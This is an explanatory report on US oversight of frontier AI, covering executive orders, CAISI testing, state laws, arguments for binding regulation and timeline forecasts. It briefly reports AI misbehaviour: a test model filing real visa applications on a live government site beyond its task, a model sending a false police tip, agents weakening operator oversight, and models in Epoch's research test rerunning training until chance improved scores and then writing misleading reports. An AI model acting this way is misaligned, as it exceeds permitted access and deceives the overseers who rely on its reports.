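# Should the US government formally oversee artificial intelligence, and is it urgent?

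## What formal oversight means and what the federal government does now

Formal oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means supervision by a public body with legal powers over AI systems or the companies that build them. A developer's promise to test its own products or let officials look at them is a looser arrangement, because the developer can back out. The American debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on these models. Companies had made pledges, the White House had issued orders, and a few states had written their own laws.

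"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators usually set a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model. California's law sets it at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This measure is crude because it tracks cost better than danger. A smaller model that is good at breaking into computers could do more harm than a larger one that isn't. But a developer can work out in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold.

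Oversight consists of four powers, and a public body can hold some of them without the rest. The power to see lets officials demand information, such as safety plans, test results and notice of accidents. The power to test lets them, or an evaluator they approve, run trials on the model itself instead of relying on the developer's account. The power to order changes lets them make a developer fix a fault, and the power to stop lets them block a release or withdraw a model already in use. The Federal Aviation Administration has all four powers over airliners: it collects incident reports, certifies designs, orders airlines to repair known faults, and grounds aircraft, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. The arguments for and against each power differ, so someone can favour compulsory accident reports and still oppose licensing models.

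Oversight can also apply to private developers or to the government's own use of AI. Government use is growing fast. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The dispute about private developers is over how much power the government should have. The government already has plenty of power over its own systems, and the dispute there is over who checks the officials using it.

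### From a reporting duty to voluntary testing

The federal government briefly claimed a binding power to require information from AI developers. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the largest models, again with 10^26 operations as the general threshold. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly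 reports, but it never finished the rule.

President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his new term in January 2025, according to the legal-news service Mondaq. This ended the reporting duty after less than fifteen months. Because the duty was created by executive order, it could last only as long as the next president chose to keep it.

The testing body survived, but its name has changed twice. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes that change as part of a wider retreat from the word "safety", in which Britain's AI Safety Institute also became the AI Security Institute. On 29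 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). By October CAISI was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

A single model revived federal interest in testing. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. CSIS recounts that the White House then briefly explored government review of models before release, for the first time under this administration. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a process for releasing models to the public "after they've been proven safe". Under an earlier outline of the order,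 the government would have asked developers for 90 days of access before public release, Defense One (2026) reported, and the administration shelved a version after industry complained of overregulation. About two weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed a narrower order.

### What the June 2026 order requires

Executive Order 14409 places duties on federal agencies but none on AI developers. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is mostly about computer security. Within 30 days, the Pentagon had to prioritize defending its own networks, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to issue binding directives for civilian agencies, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join the clearinghouse voluntarily.

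The part on frontier models gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which the NSA's director designates a model a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers, a deadline the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) put at 1 August. Under the framework, a company can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold, hand over a covered model for examination, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

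The order leaves nearly all the discretion to the developer. Designation by the NSA does not require the developer to delay a release or fix a fault. The government gets access for "up to 30 days" before the model goes to other trusted partners. Defense One described this as 30 days of access before public release, but the examination could end well before then. The order sets out no steps to follow a bad result. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports the main limit, which is that companies do not have to share information about their latest models.

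In the White House text, the order also provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a licensing or preclearance requirement. The order therefore creates no licensing power, but it does not take away a power that an agency holds under another law, and it could not prevent Congress from creating one. News reports have slightly overstated the clause. Defense One, for example, reported that the order forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance.

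The order's threshold is based on what a model can do, while the thresholds in the state laws and the Biden order are based on computing power. Capability is arguably the better test of danger, but because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check where the line falls. The threshold also considers only cyber abilities. A model would not become a covered model just because it could help someone make a pathogen or because it evaded its developer's control.

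The order relies on existing statutes in one place, where it directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The statutes cover hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Liability under them depends largely on what a person meant to do, so they fit a thief who uses an AI agent to attack a bank much better than a developer whose test model accidentally accesses someone else's website.

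### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in 2026. CAISI examines models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Its remit is therefore wider than the June order's.

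CAISI officials test participating companies' models directly, but participation is voluntary. Even if CAISI finds a model dangerous, it has no authority over the release. It does have influence, because a developer that released a model over CAISI's private objection would be taking a considerable political risk. It is hard to judge from outside how far that influence reaches.

The June order also left CAISI's role unclear. It made the Treasury, CISA and the NSA responsible for the new framework and gave the Commerce Department, through NIST, a consulting role. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the framework might build on CAISI's existing evaluations, because much of the government's technical expertise is there. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* lists Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, as a consulted or reviewing party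 across much of the order, including the classified benchmark. With so many offices involved, a developer that wants to cooperate may not know which one to contact.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to take charge of federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

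The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the members commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use (civilian and military) applications, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

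The meeting led to two ongoing projects. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, the non-binding commitment that Trump and six companies signed in September. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that on 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for carrying out the accord, including the end of the year for hiring outside auditors. Michael is designing a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and similar problems.

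In October, Anthropic disclosed the incident that had prompted the interest in reporting. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Stan reported that its leaders also said they would not tolerate late notice, weak remedies or companies that dodged responsibility. They did not name a law that a developer would break by failing to disclose an incident.

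The day after the charter meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced AI agents, meaning systems that take actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. One of the ten is to notify the government. The guidance covers less than Michael's planned system. It deals with "control incidents", in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and so breaks the limits its operator set or weakens the operator's ability to oversee it. The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. The visa applications qualify because nobody had hacked the model or told it to use the live site. The agencies also want organisations to report near-misses, which are events that stopped short of an incident but made one reasonably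 foreseeable.

This is a sensible way to learn from accidents, and it is more concrete than anything the federal government had before, but it may not bring in the reports. A developer can only disclose what it has noticed. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which the company detected in late September and reported in early October. A rule of immediate disclosure would have done little to shorten that delay, because most of it came before the company detected the tip. Developers may also hold back because a full report shows what engineers knew and when, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to see. Congress could give honest reporters some legal protection and penalise those who stay silent, but a task force working from a charter can offer or threaten much less.

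Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, expects the task force to let the six companies set up a self-regulatory body and then to assess whether it needs legal backing. He makes this forecast in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, drawing on Clayton's past as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar body for stockbrokers.

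### The state laws

Frontier developers in the United States have binding safety duties under state law. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. All three require a developer to write a safety plan, assess the dangers of its models, take steps to reduce those dangers, and publish the plan, with redactions if needed. CSIS also found these core requirements in European and international frameworks. American frontier bills focus on extreme harms, generally defining a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage.

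California places its heaviest duties on developers of models above the 10^26 threshold with yearly revenue over $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. In addition, they must send the office summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of models, an unusual duty because it covers models not released to the public. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

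New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike most of the frameworks CSIS compared, the law does not protect whistleblowers. Illinois goes further on testing than New York or California by requiring developers to bring in an outside evaluator. Both of those states considered that requirement and dropped it, New York after fierce opposition. California's final text only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

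The fines are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer above California's revenue threshold. The fines punish developers for hiding an incident, misleading the public or breaking their own published plans, so a developer that writes a weak plan, follows it and releases a dangerous model may have complied with the law.

These laws passed because their requirements are modest. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement. CSIS concludes that the heaviest proposals failed, while those close to what companies were already doing passed. Even these laws may not last, because the administration has set up a task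 force to challenge state AI laws in court and a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily suspend some of them, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Which powers rest on statute

The table sets the existing arrangements for private developers against the four powers.

| Arrangement | To see | To test | To order changes | To stop | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | No | No | Voluntary agreement |
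| Executive Order 14409 | If the developer agrees | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | No | No | Presidential order |
| Super Intelligence Force | Incident reports, system still in design | No | Public pressure only | No | White House charter |
| September accord | Internal controls and board review | Auditors the companies hire | No | No | Non-binding pledge |
| June 2026 export-control directive | No | No | No | Access by non-US citizens only | Export-control law |
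| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No | State statute |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | No | No | State statute |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Through an outside evaluator | No | No | State statute |

Of these powers, the power to order changes is the weakest. No frontier-AI law lets a state or federal official order a developer to stop running a model until it fixes a specific fault. The strongest federal action so far came on 12 June, ten days after the order that disclaimed any licensing power, when the government used export controls to cut non-US citizens off from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government has shown that it can close off much of a model's market at short notice, but it still has no standing right to examine the model beforehand.

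General law fills a little of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission, which sits on the task force, can demand special reports from companies under section 6(b) of its founding act, and it can sue a developer that deceives customers about safety. But Congress wrote section 6(b) to police trade practices, and it doesn't give the commission the right to test a model.

The president and agency heads can inspect, test, alter or switch off AI systems their own staff use without a new law, subject to the supplier's contract. Statutes give congressional committees and inspectors general their claim to information about how agencies behave. That claim mostly lets them see what agencies do rather than control it, and secrecy limits it most in military and intelligence work, where the new AI systems are going.

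## The case for binding federal oversight

Supporters of binding oversight want Congress to replace the current mixture of pledges and executive orders with powers written into law. They include advocacy groups, members of both parties in Congress and the heads of several AI companies. Most of them rely on some version of the same argument, which has four premises:

1. A failure of an AI system can harm people who never dealt with its developer.
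2. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does.
3. Competition punishes a company that is careful when its rivals are not.
4. Only a public body can compel disclosure, share secrets with the security agencies and answer to voters.

Someone could accept all four and still oppose licensing, because the premises don't all support the same powers.

### Harm to outsiders

Customers can refuse a product they think is unsafe, but that doesn't protect bystanders. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients will have had no say in how the developer tested the model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration,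 with the power to block or reverse a release.

The risk to bystanders gives the government a reason to act, but not necessarily before harm occurs. Courts can make a company pay for harm afterwards, and that prospect encourages it to be careful. This works less well when the damage could exceed what the company can pay, or when investigators can't trace an attack to a particular model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries about a swarm of AI agents doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The risk to bystanders supports testing models before release and stopping the dangerous ones when harms could reach that scale, but it supports little beyond ordinary liability for smaller harms.

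### What developers know

A developer runs internal tests on a model and may use it for months before the public sees it, so officials who wait for the release are working with old information. This supports giving officials the power to see that information before release. It also supports giving them the power to test models themselves, because a developer that only has to report results can choose which tests to run.

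The same gap in knowledge is a reason to be careful about giving officials the power to order changes. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be burdensome and ineffective. He says this is why Anthropic at first backed only transparency laws, and that the risks are now clear enough for binding ones. Even on his account, officials would need to see and test models for a while before they could sensibly tell a developer how to fix one.

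### The cost of being careful alone

A company that delays a release for testing gives its rivals a chance to win its customers. Amodei describes the danger as a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Anthropic recently put off training its next model for six weeks, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), but no law required its competitors to wait too.

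Companies that agree to slow down together might break antitrust law. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. Amodei had already acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. If a statute set the same minimum standards for every American developer, a careful company would no longer be at a disadvantage to its domestic competitors and wouldn't have to make a deal with them. The premise therefore supports common standards and the power to order changes when a company falls short of them. It offers less support for a power to see what companies are doing, beyond what is needed to check compliance.

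Competition can also favour safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them to join. After a few of these conversations, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This seems plausible for practices that engineers admire and that cost little, but less so for those that would require a rival to give up months of sales.

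### What only a public body can do

The claim that only government can compel disclosure is the strongest part of the fourth premise. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei gives METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, as an example of such an evaluator, and he cites the supervisors that regulators place inside banks as a precedent. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to the comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator such as METR has no power to fine a company for the problems it reports.

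The claim about secrets is also well founded, at least for computer security. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models and handle an encryption emergency. Some of its best tools are highly classified, so a private auditor without clearance can't find out whether a model has rediscovered something the NSA already knows, or something it fears an adversary will learn.

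Current practice falls furthest short on accountability to voters, who can't judge decisions they never hear about. VandeHei also reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and sometimes slows them. He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, treats this as a reason to legislate. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the June restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos models and a request that OpenAI temporarily withhold GPT-5.6 as a de facto licensing scheme. ARI wants a clear and fair procedure for restricting a model. This is probably the best argument for putting the power to restrict models into statute. If officials are already holding models back, a law would define when they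 may do so and give developers grounds to object.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A recent case shows how much the government's knowledge depends on what companies choose to tell it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transactions and private messages secret. The companies said that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and weren't an immediate threat to the public, and that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

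According to VandeHei, the administration and the companies had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, well before the public heard about it. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

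On 2 December, federal agencies warned the public about the discoveries and attributed them to American companies, but their warnings didn't quite match. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes an NSA notice that called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

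No federal law on frontier AI required the companies to look for these weaknesses or to report them. The companies say they told the government "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check. In July, Anthropic had published a different set of findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Publishing was reasonable because neither finding affected systems in use, and holding back the later discoveries was reasonable too. But a company with worse judgement could have published the dangerous findings, or kept them to itself, without breaking any federal AI law.

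The government may also have tried to pause the research. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies had not mentioned a pause in their joint statement, but had argued that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

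The voluntary system worked here, as an opponent of regulation could fairly point out. The companies came forward, officials had time to prepare, and the public got a warning without instructions for an attack. But it worked because these particular companies wanted it to. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately, so other developers may well find them too, and some may be less interested in telling Washington.

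The case therefore strongly supports a legal duty to report discoveries like these within a fixed time. A reporting duty alone could backfire, because a company that doesn't want to report has a reason not to look, so it would work better alongside a duty to test. The case offers much less support for the power to order changes or to stop a model. Blocking a model's release wouldn't have removed the weaknesses. The main remedy was for everyone else to replace their encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027.

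### Who holds the position

ARI wants the most complete version. It sets six minimum conditions for a federal law:

- Developers must not set the safety standards alone.
- The standards must be mandatory, with government holding the final authority to set and enforce them.
- Models must pass substantive testing before release, and evaluation must continue afterwards, with public results.
- The law must provide a defined procedure for pausing, restricting or prohibiting a model in the most serious cases.
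- Independent evaluators must verify that developers comply.
- Federal law may displace state law only narrowly, and only if the other conditions are met.

Together, these conditions cover all four powers. ARI would have the government do the independent checking at first, because no mature market of private evaluators exists yet. The government would later hand some of that work to evaluators it has approved.

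Zoë Baird, a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress who previously advised the Commerce Secretary, is less sure what the final law should contain. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) wants Congress to immediately require independent reviewers inside the companies and a government safety review. A commission would then have six months to produce a first report on the government's role, developers' duties and the means of enforcement. She points out that NIST, where CAISI sits, builds consensus standards and isn't a regulator. She models the commission on those that rethought American intelligence after the Cold War and after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

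The Democratic senator Adam Schiff has argued mainly for a law requiring every AI company to accept independent monitors, who would work inside the company, evaluate risks and report them. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites social media as a warning, because Congress left those companies to regulate themselves and he thinks that failed. His proposal mostly concerns powers to inspect and test. In the House, Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan push for urgent regulation in September, which Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026) links to fears about cyberattacks and national security. Representatives Lori Trahan and Sara Jacobs also support federal oversight, as does Celeste Maloy, a Republican.

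AI companies' own leaders have made some of the most alarming public statements about the technology. On 23 September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei said AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, the developers asked for international safety standards and warned that AI could escape human control, help people make biological weapons and concentrate power in too few hands. *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the United States opposed new international governance structures for AI.

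What a company asks of Washington is better evidence of its position on federal oversight than what it asks of the UN, because it can ask the UN for standards without accepting a regulator at home. VandeHei and Allen describe a second round of appeals around 30 November. Amodei suggested that Congress let the government block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said "there is no path forward without regulation".

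The companies disagree much more about the power to stop a model. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares their policy statements. Anthropic wants an agency that can block a release. OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's main testing body but doesn't address whether it could block a release. Google would have developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision, and Meta rejects any review before release. So it is misleading to say that "the industry" wants binding oversight.

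### Whether companies want rules to shut out rivals

Baird thinks the companies' warnings should settle whether the government needs to act, because industries don't usually lobby for their own regulation. But a large company can gain from regulation that hurts its smaller competitors more. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes this objection to Amodei's plan and calls it "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs. He says a big developer can absorb them, especially if it sells a single family of models, but they would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses are starting to use.

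Supporters answer that the law can exempt small companies, as California's does from its heaviest duties. In principle, this meets much of the objection, though Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden of compliance. Exempting small developers may also exempt some of the smaller models that safety advocates have long warned about, particularly those that anyone can download and alter.

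The companies' motives are a good reason to distrust bills they draft, but don't refute the four premises. A hospital patient is just as exposed to a cyberattack whether or not Anthropic would profit from regulation. Karpf is as suspicious of Amodei as Sacks is, and observes that Amodei isn't concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Yet Karpf concludes that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. If self-interest is the problem, leaving the companies to write their own safety rules is a poor solution. ARI's condition that government have the final say over standards addresses the problem more directly, although the large developers would still have more money and more experts to influence the officials who write them.

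## The case for acting now rather than later

Someone can believe that Congress should give a public body binding powers over frontier models and still see no reason to hurry. A hospital patient will be just as exposed to a cyberattack in 2035, and developers will presumably still know more than officials do. The argument from urgency needs three further premises:

- AI systems may become much more dangerous within a few years.
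- Laws and agencies take a long time to build.
- Some of the harm can't be undone.

The first premise is already true for computer security. Amodei argued in June 2026 that Mythos had shown that cyber risks are real, that biological risks may soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. Most of the recent alarm is about automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. If each generation speeds up work on the next (recursive self-improvement), models could become dangerous in less time than an agency needs to write a rule. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, calls this threat "time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively".

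Recent experience suggests that government oversight takes a long time to set up. The Commerce Department took eleven months to propose the reporting rule that President Biden had ordered, and never finished it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. Both measures mostly involve paperwork. An agency that tests models itself would probably take longer to set up, because it would also have to hire engineers whom the AI companies want.

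The third premise is true of some harms. A court can make a company pay for a damaged website, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, once copies have spread. Rules that delay medical research can also do permanent harm, because patients may die before a cure arrives. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

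### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change the course of a new technology but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Social media, which Schiff cites as a warning, fits this pattern. Few legislators could have written a good law about it in 2006, and by the time they had the evidence, the companies had billions of users.

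AI regulation has already run into the first half of the dilemma. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that lawmakers were assuming that better models come from more pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers were by then turning to "reasoning", in which a finished model spends more computing power on each answer, and a threshold based on training computation can miss that. Caputo also reported growing evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that pretraining and the other main sources of progress had all kept working. A regulator who kept the old rules in early 2025 would therefore have missed some progress, but rewriting them on the assumption that pretraining was stalling might also have missed some.

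In Collingridge's terms, a government that waits learns more about a technology but loses some of its ability to control it. This trade-off looks worse than usual for AI. If progress speeds up, officials will have less time in which they know enough to act and can still act effectively. They also don't automatically learn more by waiting, because much of the evidence is inside the companies. Requiring companies to share information early would ease the dilemma, since it commits the government to little and would help officials find out what else they need to do.

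### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects dangerous AI very soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), the group forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down substantially. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

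A larger panel gave much later dates in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if so, in what year.

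The institute's definition required a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert thought this 80 per cent likely before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

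Part of the gap arises because the two groups were forecasting different things. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in its own data centre years before anyone sold an affordable system that could do every office job. But the AI Futures Project also thinks AI could well surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would take at least as much ability as the panel's milestone, so the two groups also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

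The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of a report by METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate on a score that combines many tests. Other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80 per cent of the extra speed came from AI itself. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues infer.

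This is thin evidence for such a confident forecast. METR described the 80 per cent as a guess, and it covers a single company. The public version of the report also omits the evidence for its important claim that faster growth in training computation can't explain the acceleration. Still, the result surprised the forecasters, who three months earlier had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive model. Their new extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

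The AI Futures Project has tended to expect too much too soon. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. The project's forecast dates have also shifted. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the forecasts little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but a large revision followed less than three months later.

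The panel has erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. Its experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. METR measured a preview of Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the last 18 months of progress the most, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

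The panel's dates are probably too late, given this record and because its members answered before METR's report, but that doesn't mean 2027 is right. Legislators can't count on having until 2050, nor can they be confident that AI will transform research next year.

### A test of AI as a researcher

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found evidence against the earliest dates. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper on that method, 3,000 hours each on AI chips and no internet access.

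Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, the figure was 15 per cent, and Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and then wrote misleading reports. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better, but didn't fully solve the task.

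Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", though they add that progress has been exceptionally fast. The latest models also fall short on more ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

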